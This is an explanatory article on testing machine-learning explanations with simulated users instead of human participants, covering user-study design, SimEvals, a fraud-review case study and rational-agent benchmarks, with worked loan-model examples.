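# Simulated users for evaluating explanations of machine learning models, and the lack of canonical tasks in interpretability research

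## What does it mean to test an explanation on its users?

Banks, hospitals and courts make or inform decisions about people using machine learning models, which are programs that work out their own rule from past examples. The rule is often too large and complex for anyone to read. Researchers in explainable AI, which many of them call interpretability research, try to describe such a rule, or one of its outputs, in a form that a person can use. They have many methods for producing explanations but no settled way to tell which of them work.

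The most direct test is a user study, in which researchers give people a task, show the explanation to only some of them, and compare the results. User studies take time, money and participants, and another team can rarely repeat one exactly. Some researchers therefore replace the participants with a program, called a simulated user, which may be anything from a small trained classifier to a large language model. How far to trust it depends on the role it fills, that of a person using an explanation to answer a question.

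### A loan, an explanation and a question

An invented loan model starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 0.4 for each thousand pounds of income, subtracts 0.8 for each percent of income that goes on debt, and adds 2 for each year in the current job. The bank lends to applicants who score 50 or more. The average applicant earns £50,000, spends 30 percent of it on debt, has five years in the job and scores 56. Maria earns £40,000, spends 45 percent of it on debt and has six years in the job. She scores 42, so the bank turns her down.

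A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, designed so that the numbers add up from the model's average output to the output at hand. For a model as simple as this one, with features that vary independently, each attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the average:

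φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Maria's income gets 0.4 × (40 − 50) = −4, her debt gets −0.8 × (45 − 30) = −12, and her years in the job get 2 × (6 − 5) = +2. These add up to −14, which is the full change from 56 to 42.

A test could ask a loan officer who has seen only the attribution and the averages whether the model would approve Maria if she cut her debt payments to 30 percent, or if she instead got a raise to £50,000. Cutting her debt payments to the average removes the −12 and brings her to 54, so the model would approve her. The raise removes only the −4 and leaves her at 46, so it would not. This reasoning works because the model is a straight-line formula. In a more complicated model, a feature's effect depends on the other features. SHAP averages over all the orders in which the features could enter, so resetting one feature need not change the score by exactly its attribution, and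 a careful reader could answer wrongly. Whether the explanation helps depends on the model, the question and the reader, so nobody can judge it from the three numbers alone.

Other methods would give the officer a different kind of explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, counting the nearest copies most. The formula's weights are the explanation. Anchors, a later method from the same group, produces an if-then rule ("debt above 40 percent and income under £45,000"), and the model's output very probably stays the same when the rule's conditions hold. A generalised additive model needs no separate explanation method, because it computes its output by adding up one curve per feature, and a person can look at the curves.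 Concept explanations describe an output through higher-level notions, such as the objects or shapes in an image. Free-text rationales are justifications in ordinary sentences, and language models now write them about their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested these with 28 volunteers.

All of this concerns an explanation's content. The explanation interface is the screen, chart, text or dialogue that presents the content to a person. Maria's −4, −12 and +2 could appear as coloured bars, as a sentence or as a chatbot's replies. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) kept the interface the same and varied the content. They drew every method's numbers as the same kind of horizontal bar chart, so that participants couldn't tell the methods apart by their looks.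 *SimXAI* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the interface instead, by giving an existing explanation chatbot, TalkToModel, a new conversational layer. Over 30 sessions, people answered more questions correctly than the 53.3 percent achieved with the old layer, and 80 percent of them preferred the new one. The experiment doesn't completely separate interface from content, because a conversational layer also interprets what the user is asking, and part of the gain may come from fetching the right explanation.

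### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the possible tests into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. The bank's own loan officers, for example, work through real files with and without attributions, and the researcher counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) uses a different measure for refused applicants like Maria. It multiplies whether the applicant follows the advice by what she gains if she does, so advice that nobody follows scores zero, even if it is perfect.

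Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people doing a simplified task. Members of the public replace the loan officers and answer short questions that preserve the essence of the job. This is cheaper and gives the researcher more control, but the results may not hold for the real task. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people trusted different explanations in the simplified task than in the actual decision task.

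Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a score, called a proxy metric, from the explanation and the explained model (the model whose behaviour the explanation describes). The score might measure how few features the explanation mentions or how closely LIME's formula tracks the model near Maria's application. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or measure being used, though they also allowed it for immature methods and when human experiments would be unethical. Kenny and colleagues give an example of how it goes wrong. A counterfactual explanation lists changes that would flip the decision, and developers often tune it to change as few features as possible, but Maria may not be able to act on the shortest list.

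Two human-grounded tasks are common. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and predicts the explained model's output, whether or not that output is the right decision. In counterfactual simulation, the participant predicts how the output changes when the input changes, as in the question about Maria's debt. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally framed this second task as asking people what they would have to change to get a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people inputs that were already edited and asked only for the prediction, because predictions are easier to collect in bulk than inventive edits. A model's simulatability is how well people do at these tasks. Scoring is easy because researchers can run the explained model and compare its outputs with the predictions. But an officer could predict the loan model's outputs perfectly and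 still not know when to overrule it.

### What a user study involves

Most of the work in a user study comes before the first session. The researcher has to decide what to measure (Rong and colleagues group the options into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of person and model), write a script, obtain ethics approval and consent, and preferably register the hypotheses publicly so that nobody can pick a flattering result afterwards. The study should include a control group that sees no explanation. Without one, it can compare explanations with each other but can't show whether any of them is better than none. The participants should also resemble the eventual users. Rong and colleagues give the example of a loan interface for bank customers, which shouldn't be tested on computer science students because they may already know how explanations work.

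Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They paid them $15 an hour and assigned each at random to one of ten conditions, each pairing one of five explanation methods with one of two datasets. One dataset held film reviews, and the other held records of individuals, from which the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They removed two participants based on a screening test and dropped the data of another who had finished suspiciously fast.

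In the forward simulation test, each student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new inputs again. The explanation's score is the gain in accuracy from the first round to the second. The new inputs never came with explanations, because LIME displays the predicted probability, which would have given away the answer. The researchers also balanced the new inputs so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on half. A student who ignored the model and guessed the true label would therefore have matched the model's output only about half the time.

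The experiment produced 2,166 responses from 39 completed tests (ten students took a second one). With both kinds of simulation pooled, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 9 points. On the film reviews, the average changes ranged from −2 to +4 points, with margins of 9 to 13. Margins that wide would have made a real improvement of 5 points indistinguishable from noise, and halving them would take roughly four times as many students and test items. The students' ratings of the explanations could not replace these tests, because Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the ratings predicted who answered correctly.

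Paying people to test explanations can be inexpensive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a small evaluation with 12 people from the recruitment site Prolific. Each judged explanations for ten claims under the neutral labels A, B and C, and passed two attention checks. They received £3 each for about 20 minutes, a total of £36 before fees. Experts can be harder to recruit. Rong and colleagues mention one study with fourteen medical professionals and another with five radiologists.

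Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) counted 18,254 papers in the field and found 128, or 0.7 percent, that did. That figure is probably much too low, because a paper was counted only if its title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and the search terms did not cover "user study", the field's usual term. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had evaluated with users, which is still a small share for a field whose central claim is about what people understand.

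### More arms than participants

Suppose the bank wants to know which explanation to adopt. It has six explanation methods, three settings for each (such as how many features to show), three interfaces, and two tasks that its staff perform. That makes 6 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations, or arms, and a no-explanation group for each task brings the total to 110. Rong and colleagues put the average at around 350 participants for studies in which each person sees a single arm and needs no special expertise. Spread over 110 arms, that is about three people per arm. A modest 35 per arm would take 3,850 people.

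Having each participant complete all 110 arms wouldn't be practical either, because it would take almost 37 hours at 20 minutes per arm, and whatever a person learned in one arm would carry over to the next. Also, with 108 comparisons against a control group and the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about five explanations would appear to help or hurt even if none had any effect.

The researcher also can't safely drop factors from the grid. Dinu and colleagues asked 796 people to pick the more accurate of two models of Airbnb prices by looking at explanations of both. They varied four explanation conditions, two versions of the data, ten settings for the number of features shown and ten listings. This made 800 combinations, with about ten of the 7,960 answers for each. On the version of the data with fewer features, people chose correctly 55.1 percent of the time with the weights of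 a simple linear model (ridge regression) and 52.6 percent with SHAP. On the version with eight more features, they chose correctly 46.7 percent of the time with the ridge weights and 69.5 percent with SHAP. Testing only one version would therefore have led to the wrong choice of method for the other. Random bars, included as a placebo, reached 60.2 percent on the larger version, perhaps because people picked the model with the lower displayed error. Dinu and colleagues conclude that exhaustive evaluation is intractable.

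*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers in practice test a few methods, often chosen for their popularity, at their default settings. The paper proposes an alternative, SimEvals, which trains a model to answer the study's questions. More generally, a researcher could give a simulated user the same file, explanation and question that a participant would get, score its answers against the same key, and repeat this for all 110 arms. The simulated user does not get tired, and unlike a loan officer, it can be reset between arms so that it starts each one with the same knowledge. Testing a revised explanation requires another run instead of another round of recruitment.

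Evaluation with simulated users involves no people, so it still belongs to the lowest level of Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme. Unlike a proxy metric, it includes a task with right and wrong answers, but it is much harder to establish whether it includes anything resembling a user.

### Screening candidates or replacing people

The bank could screen explanations by running simulated users through all the arms and keeping the best four or five for people to test. The simulated users only have to put the candidates in roughly the right order, and the user study will catch any useless explanation that slips through. The more serious mistake is ranking a good explanation near the bottom, because no person will ever see it. A prudent researcher would also send a few rejected candidates to the user study to find out how often that happens.

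Replacing real users with simulated ones requires far more of the simulation, because its result is the finding and no later study corrects it. A rough ranking isn't enough for a bank that needs to know whether its officers would catch 5 percent more bad loans or 30 percent more. The bank would also need to know about the officers who misread the chart, ignore it, or trust it too much.

Simulated users can also help researchers pilot a study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool in which the researcher specifies a population and a language model generates 50 fictional members of it, each with a biography. The researcher uses their answers to check the draft questions before real participants answer them.

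Researchers who build simulated users for testing explanations mostly claim only that they can screen explanations. Chen and colleagues write that SimEvals should "inform, not replace" studies with people. They warn that a simulated user's accuracy does not predict human accuracy, and that only statistically clear differences between explanations deserve attention. Rong and colleagues thought it was not yet realistic to replace human studies, because cognitive biases and other factors also affect people's decisions. Kenny and colleagues, who use language models, also do not expect their results to replace user testing. But their recommended workflow makes it optional to pilot the shortlisted methods with people, and a researcher who skips the pilot has replaced the user study with a simulation.

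## How does a trained model stand in for study participants?

SimEvals replaces the participant with an ordinary machine learning model. The researcher trains this model on what participants would see and the correct answers, then tests it on new cases. Chen, Plumb and colleagues proposed the idea in a 2021 workshop paper, *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation*, as a step between proxy metrics and user studies. Their 2022 paper turned it into a general procedure and added new experiments with people.

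Earlier simulated users mostly followed rules that researchers wrote by hand. For example, the one in the Anchors paper checked whether an anchor's conditions held for a new input and predicted the output accordingly. To write such a rule, researchers must first know how a person ought to use the explanation, whereas a trained model learns this from examples. Pruthi and colleagues had already trained simulated users on language tasks, but they measured whether explanations helped during training and weren't trying to copy a user study. Chen and colleagues point out that the automatic results differed significantly from the results with people.

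### From a loan file to a test score

The researcher first chooses a dataset, a model to explain and a question with a correct answer. For the invented loan model, the question could be whether the bank lends to a given applicant, and the researcher finds the answer by running the model.

The researcher then turns everything that a participant would see into a row of numbers. In the SHAP arm, Maria's row is her file followed by her three attributions:

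(40, 45, 6, −4, −12, +2) → refused

In the arm without explanations, the row contains only the first three numbers. For LIME, its weights replace the attributions. For Anchors, the row lists the rule's lower and upper limits for each feature.

Next, the researcher trains a separate classifier for each arm and tests it on applicants it has not seen. The training corresponds to the practice round of a user study. Only the arms with clearly higher test accuracy are worth showing to people.

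In this example, the SHAP classifier could score 100 percent with a simple rule. The attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score of 56, and the bank lends at 50, so it lends whenever the attributions add up to −6 or more. Maria's add up to −14, so the bank refuses her. A classifier can learn this rule from enough examples, but a loan officer may see the same three numbers and never think to add them. Test accuracy therefore measures how much information about the answer the display contains in a form this classifier can learn to use, and does not predict how well people will do.

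The result also depends on how many examples the classifier gets. SHAP computes its attributions from the file and the loan model, so with enough examples a classifier could learn the loan model from the files alone and gain nothing from the explanation. In Chen and colleagues' forward simulation task, accuracy without explanations rose from 82.3 percent after 16 training examples to 88.7 percent after 1,000. In their other two tasks, they trained a new model to explain for every question, so the simulated user couldn't memorise how one model behaves.

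A high score also doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model. If someone reversed the sign of every attribution, the classifier would learn the reversed rule just as easily, but the display would mislead a person. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to check faithfulness separately and to discount high scores for complicated explanations. Their simulation also omits how explanations are presented and the limits of human memory and reasoning. A later system, XAIsim2real, tries to add those limits.

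### Three comparisons with people

Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. The simulated figures below are from the largest setting they report for each task, which was 1,000 training examples for the first two and 1,000 data points per question for the third.

| Task | Display | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
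| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual simulation | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | Generalised additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Missing-values bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | Generalised additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In each task, the display that worked best for people was also the best or joint best for simulated users. But people were 12 to 36 points less accurate than simulated users, and the ranking of the other displays isn't reliable. In the counterfactual task, the bottom three displays ranked in the opposite order for people and simulated users, although the differences among them were too small to be statistically clear.

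The human figures for forward simulation come from the students in Hase and Bansal's study, and they fit the comparison only loosely because the 70.7 percent baseline and LIME's gain on the income data both average over forward and counterfactual simulation. When Hase and Bansal separated the two tests and pooled the two datasets, LIME raised accuracy on forward simulation by 5.7 points, with a margin of error of 9 points, and Anchors raised it by 0.9 points.

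The students and the simulated users also took different tests. On forward simulation, the students saw no explanation, while the simulated users saw the explanation for each input whose output they had to predict, including LIME's estimate of that output. When Chen and colleagues kept only LIME's weights, accuracy after 16 training examples fell from 94.2 to 86.3 percent, below the 89.2 percent for Anchors. The gap between LIME and Anchors is within the noise, and LIME was ahead again after 1,000 examples. Still, some of the apparent agreement with the students probably comes from having shown the simulated users LIME's estimate of the output.

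Separating the tests also changes which explanation looks best for people. Hase and Bansal's own prototype method, which shows the stored example that the model treats as most similar to the input, raised accuracy on counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points but lowered it on forward simulation by 2.6. The counterfactual gain was the only statistically clear one when they split the results by test. They also describe a question on which explanations failed. The model had rated a film review positive, and Anchors gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The edited review said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and gave the student no information about the new output. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right.

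For the counterfactual task, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 per arm. The workers saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price and judged whether making it longer would raise the price. In three of the arms, they also saw an importance score for each measurement. They practised on 15 items with feedback, then answered 15 more without it. The LIME group averaged 69.4 percent, with a margin of error of about 12 points because many of the workers learned to use the scores but others didn't. The other groups did no better than guessing.

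### Why LIME answers the furniture question and SHAP does not

LIME's formula approximates the model only near the item being explained, so its weight for length is roughly the slope of the price with respect to length at that point. The workers had to decide whether a longer item costs more, and a positive slope means that it does.

SHAP compares the item with the average, and its score measures how far the current length pushes the price up or down. This differs from the effect of changing the feature, even in the loan model. Maria's income has an attribution of −4 because she earns less than average, but a raise would still increase her score. LIME's weight of +0.4 has the right sign for the effect of a raise. In a pilot of the furniture study, Chen and colleagues told participants in the instructions that a positive score meant the measurement contributed to a high price. Several participants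 took this as a strategy for answering the questions, so the researchers shortened the instructions.

Someone who knows the average income could still work out the right direction for Maria. The furniture prices rule this out because they come from a curved formula:

price = 30 + (height − a)² − (length − b)²

The researchers drew a and b at random for each item, and for about half of the items they swapped the signs of the two squared terms. If b is 12.5, lengths of 11.5 and 13.5 both contribute −1 to the price, compared with an average contribution of about −8.3, so SHAP gives both lengths the same score of about +7.3. But lengthening the item raises its price at 11.5, where the slope is +2, and lowers it at 13.5, where the slope is −2. The generalised additive model had the same problem because the display showed only its contribution at the current length, not the full curve, which would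 have shown the slope.

This is a fair test of whether SimEvals can detect an explanation that contains the answer, but it's an easy one because LIME differs so clearly from the other explanations. Even so, the type of classifier mattered. Chen and colleagues normally used a small neural network, which reached 92.9 percent accuracy with LIME after four examples. When they used LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, accuracy with LIME was 48 percent after 16 examples and 99.6 percent after 64. A researcher who trained LightGBM on about as many examples as the workers practiced on would have rejected LIME, the only explanation that helped the workers.

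### Finding a fault in the training data

The third task is about a whole model instead of a single output. In the faulty version, someone filled in the missing ages of some high earners in the training data with the average age, 38. The participant has to tell from the explanations whether this happened. In an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues, 4 of 11 data scientists noticed the problem while exploring a model with SHAP or a generalised additive model.

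Chen and colleagues used simulated users to find out how much a participant would need to see. The simulated users' accuracy was 63.2 percent with SHAP attributions for one person per question, 84 percent with ten people, and almost perfect with a hundred. The researchers therefore showed their human participants, again 20 per arm, scatter plots that summarised 1,000 people at a time. Participants with SHAP or the additive model did clearly better than those with LIME or with the model's outputs alone. LIME was the best explanation for the furniture question, so no single ranking of explanation methods fits both tasks.

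The simulated result depends on how common the fault is. Kaur and colleagues reported altering 10 percent of the relevant records, but Chen and colleagues matched Kaur's published chart more closely by altering 30 percent. At 10 percent, simulated accuracy with SHAP averaged 82.3 percent and varied greatly between runs.

SimEvals can also clearly show that an explanation is unhelpful for a task. In another experiment, simulated users had to detect wrong labels in a dataset of dog photographs. They scored above 95 percent when they saw the model's predictions, but only 50 to 65 percent when they saw heat maps of the pixels that influenced the model. This fits an earlier user study in which people relied on the predictions to find such errors.

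### The fraud analysts

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried SimEvals on fraud review, a job that professionals do every day. An online retailer uses a model to score each transaction for fraud from 0 to 1,000. The retailer generally approves transactions below 500 and declines those above 617 automatically, and three analysts review the ones in between.

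Two user studies had already tested explanations on these same three analysts. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, used a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent, and measured accuracy. The analysts were most accurate when they saw only the transaction. Showing them the model's score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations recovered part of the loss. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, restored the real fraud rate of 15 percent, let the analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 transactions per arm. They also replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, which is the revenue that wrong decisions lose as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the costs they estimated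 for this retailer, it works out as:

regret = (0.8 × value of blocked legitimate orders + 3 × value of missed frauds) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

Approving a legitimate order is worth 4 times the order's value, which counts the sale itself plus three times its value in future business. A blocked customer has a 50 percent chance of abandoning the sale and a 10 percent chance of never coming back, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 of the order's value. A missed fraud costs three times the order's value. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, and misses 7 frauds and blocks 10 legitimate orders. The analyst loses $2,100 on the frauds and $800 on the blocked orders. The 85 legitimate orders could have brought in $34,000, so the regret is $2,900 / $34,000, or 8.5 percent.

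The real analysts had a regret of 8.9 percent with the score alone. Their regret was 9.7 percent with TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees), 10.0 percent with TreeInterpreter (another attribution method for such models) and 11.6 percent with LIME, but none of these differences was statistically clear. When Amarasinghe and colleagues presented randomly chosen features as an explanation, the regret was 9.0 percent. The explanations increased the average time per transaction from 51 seconds to between 58 and 67. The analysts also felt surer of their decisions with LIME and TreeInterpreter, although the decisions were no better.

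Martin and colleagues then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, for each explanation method. Each forest predicted whether a transaction was fraudulent from its 112 features, the fraud model's score and the six attributions that the analysts had seen. The researchers trained each forest on 1,000 transactions and validated it on the 500 others that the analysts had judged with that explanation.

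| Display | Fraud model by itself | Simulated users | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

The table gives percent dollar regret, so lower is better. The analysts' 9.2 percent for the score alone is a recalculation of the earlier 8.9 percent. No explanation was clearly better than the score alone for either group, and Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence for running SimEvals before a user study.

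### How far the fraud results agree

The agreement is weak evidence because neither study found a difference and both were too small to detect a modest one. At a fraud rate of 15 percent, 500 transactions contain only about 75 frauds, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the analysts with LIME runs from 8.7 to 14.5 percent. Almost any imprecise simulation would also have found no difference. The agreement also depends on which user study is used as the reference, because a simulated finding of no benefit would have conflicted with the earlier study, in which participants did better with explanations than with the score alone.

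The point estimates rank the arms differently for the simulated users and the analysts. A researcher relying on the simulated users would have recommended TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP over showing no explanation, but the analysts did best with no explanation. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, although four arms are too few for it to mean much.

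Each arm used different transactions, and some sets seem to have been harder than others. The arms rank in the same order for the simulated users as for the fraud model alone, which uses no explanations. Martin and colleagues mention as a further point of agreement that both groups did worst with LIME, but the fraud model also did worst on LIME's transactions. Relative to the fraud model, the simulated users reduced regret by 37 percent with LIME, 30 percent with TreeInterpreter, 27 percent with the score only and 26 percent with TreeSHAP. This rough adjustment for difficulty moves LIME from last place to first.

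The simulated user receives the fraud model's score, so it could parrot the model by applying a cut-off to that score and ignoring everything else, including the explanation. To check for this, Martin and colleagues compared the simulated users' regret with the fraud model's own. The simulated users had lower regret in every arm with an explanation, so they were probably using something besides the score. But regret also fell in the arm without explanations, from 13.3 to 9.7 percent, so the extra information could have come from the transaction's 112 features. To show that the explanation itself contributed, the researchers would have had to train simulated users with and without it and compare them on the same transactions.

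The simulated users weren't much use for predicting individual decisions either. Martin and colleagues measured how often a simulated user gave a higher fraud probability to a transaction the analyst considered fraudulent than to one the analyst didn't. Chance would be 50 percent. The simulated users scored 73 percent for TreeInterpreter, 73 percent for TreeSHAP and 68 percent for LIME, while the corresponding figures for the fraud model's score alone were 73, 70 and 70 percent. This isn't surprising, since the simulated users were trained to detect fraud, without data on the analysts' decisions. They also don't account for reading time, so they could not have revealed that the explanations slowed the analysts down.

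In the same paper, SimEvals looks more useful as a source of ideas for new studies. Martin and colleagues used it to test what would happen if analysts saw only the score and the explanation, without the full transaction. Simulated regret rose from 7.1 to 7.2 percent with TreeInterpreter and from 10.3 to 15.2 percent with LIME. LIME tended to highlight the same few features, and only 31 of the 112 ever appeared in its explanations, compared with 104 for TreeInterpreter. Reading six features instead of 112 could save analysts a lot of time, but only a study with real analysts could show whether they can work that way.

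### From classifiers to language models

More recent evaluations give the prediction task to a language model. *ConSim* (2025) has language models predict the explained model's outputs from concept explanations, which tests both the concepts and how well the explanation communicates them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare feature attributions put into words with the rationales language models give for their own answers. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) goes beyond prediction and has language models play different kinds of users in conversation with an explanation chatbot, which a classifier with a fixed set of numeric inputs cannot do.

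Language models raise a problem similar to parroting. The random forest in the fraud study could have copied a score that the researchers gave it, and a language model may be able to work out the answer from the input alone. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which replicates and extends *ConSim*, warns that language models used in this way can bypass the explanations, and looks for ways to force the models to rely on them.

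## Can human limits of memory and reasoning be built into a simulated user?

A trained classifier can use every number in a display, whereas people forget examples, avoid arithmetic and stop reading early. Cognitive scientists have studied these limits for decades, but Rong and colleagues found that user studies of explanations hardly use their work. A few research groups have tried to build such limits into simulated users. Their models are easiest to understand when compared with a simulated user that has no limits, whose score shows how much a display could help anyone.

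### The best possible reader

Suppose the loan model approves 60 of every 100 applicants, and a loan officer has to predict its decisions. With no information about the applicants, the officer does best by always answering "approve", which is right 60 percent of the time. The bank then shows the officer whether each applicant's debt attribution is positive or negative. The model approves 45 of the 50 applicants with a positive attribution and 15 of the 50 with a negative one. The officer now does best by answering "approve" for a positive attribution and "refuse" for a negative one, which is right 45 + 35 = 80 percent of the time.

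If the officers score 70 percent, they have gained half of the 20 points that the display makes possible. Training can't help them gain the 20 points from 80 to 100, because the display lacks the information they would need. All three attributions together provide that information, because their sum gives the decision. If the officers see all three and still score 70 percent, they missed the other 30 points because they didn't use information they had.

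*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) sets out this reasoning as a general method. The rational baseline is the best score without the display (60 percent in the example), and the rational benchmark is the best score with it (80 percent):

R(display) = average over displays v of [highest expected score of any answer, given v]

The imaginary agent knows how often each display goes with each correct answer, and it always picks the answer with the highest expected score. Nobody who sees only the same display can do better on average. The paper applies the method to an earlier experiment in which people made decisions from charts of uncertain outcomes. An agent that ignored the charts would earn 1.57 million simulated dollars, and an agent that read them perfectly would earn 1.77 million with every type of chart. The charts therefore all contained the same useful information,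 and any real difference in people's earnings came from how they read or used it. Perfect reading is a generous assumption, though, because one type of chart was an animation that the agent would have to watch forever to learn the whole distribution.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) apply the benchmark to explanations and prove that a rational agent who already has the input and the model's output gains nothing from an explanation. The explanation is computed from the input and output, so it can't add information to them. If SHAP helps a loan officer who also has the applicant's file, it must be because the officer can't work out everything the file implies. An ideal simulated user with access to the file would gain nothing from any explanation method.

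To tell explanations apart, Guo and colleagues work out how well the agent would do with the explanation alone. This splits the value of the file into two parts:

R(file) − R(nothing) = [R(explanation) − R(nothing)] + [R(file) − R(explanation)]

The first bracket is what a perfect reader gets from the explanation alone, and the second is what only the file can add. Guo and colleagues warn that ranking explanations by the first bracket may not match their usefulness in practice, because an explanation can also help a person use the file better. They raise a similar objection to the accuracy that SimEvals measures.

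Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two older experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that most influenced a classifier raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The benchmark helps explain the difference. People's unaided judgements of the hotel reviews captured only about a fifth of the value a perfect reader would have got from the text, so they had a lot of room to improve. In the second experiment, the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure, although they applied it after the results were known.

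In the hotel review task, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 10), although random highlights contain no information about the classifier. An account based purely on information does not easily explain this gain. The highlights may have made people read more carefully.

Guo and colleagues describe ways of weakening the agent to make it more like a person. A misinformed agent sees only a blurred version of the file, and benefits when the explanation is easier to read than the file itself. A misoptimising agent knows the probabilities but doesn't always choose the best action, and benefits when the explanation helps it judge whether the model is right. An agent with no background knowledge benefits only if the explanation directly reveals something about the answer. These are mathematical definitions, and Guo and colleagues don't measure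 how blurred a real loan officer's view of a file is.

### Explanations with a chosen property

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, build specific human limits into a simulated user and test it against people. With their system, XAIsim2real, they construct explanations that do well on one measurable property, to find which property each task needs. A study that finds LIME beats Anchors may not show why, which makes it little help with the next task.

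Their explanations are feature attributions that work like LIME's weights. Multiplying each feature by its attribution and adding up the results should approximately reproduce the model's output. If w is the list of attributions for an input x, and w·x is that weighted sum, the three properties are:

sparsity loss = number of attributions in w that aren't zero

faithfulness loss = average over nearby inputs x′ of (f(x′) − w·x′)²

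robustness loss = largest value of ‖w − w′‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over inputs x′ within distance r of x

Here f is the model being explained, and w′ is the explanation that x′ would get. Lower is better for all three. When the model gives a yes-or-no answer, the faithfulness loss is the share of nearby inputs for which the sign of w·x′ doesn't match the model's answer.

The loan model's own weights (0.4, −0.8 and 2, together with its constant of 50) have a faithfulness loss of zero because they are the model, and a robustness loss of zero because they are the same for every applicant. Their sparsity loss is 3, not counting the constant. Setting the weight for income to zero would reduce this to 2, but the formula would then omit income's contribution.

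For a more complicated model, faithfulness and robustness also conflict. Nofshin and colleagues wrote three models for their study. One adds rapid waves to a straight line. A faithful explanation of it has to follow each wave, so it changes from one input to the next, while a robust explanation describes only the line. Another model uses one feature to choose which other feature decides each case. The third switches between four linear formulas.

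To build an explanation, the researchers look for the most faithful attributions among those that have the desired property:

minimise faithfulness loss, subject to property loss = 0

Taken literally, this would make every attribution in a sparse explanation zero. In practice, the sparse explanations keep two non-zero attributions, and the robust ones use the same attributions for every case. The study compares four kinds of explanation: faithful, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust.

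### A decision tree that does two sums

Nofshin and colleagues simulate the user with a decision tree that applies at most two yes-or-no tests before making a prediction, because they assume that people would struggle to learn anything deeper in one session. They train the tree on only ten examples, about as many as a participant could study. To imitate limited memory, they round every number to one significant figure.

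In forward simulation, the tree receives the input, the attributions and their weighted sum. A second version has a limited cognitive budget, so its sum includes only the two features with the largest attributions. The user study shows why this matters. Participants diagnosed imaginary aliens as healthy or sick, and one screen showed these measurements (here divided by 100) and attributions:

| Measurement | Value | Attribution | Product |
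|---|---|---|---|
| Core temperature | 0.9 | −0.13 | −0.117 |
| Glow | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Antenna length | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Hearing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

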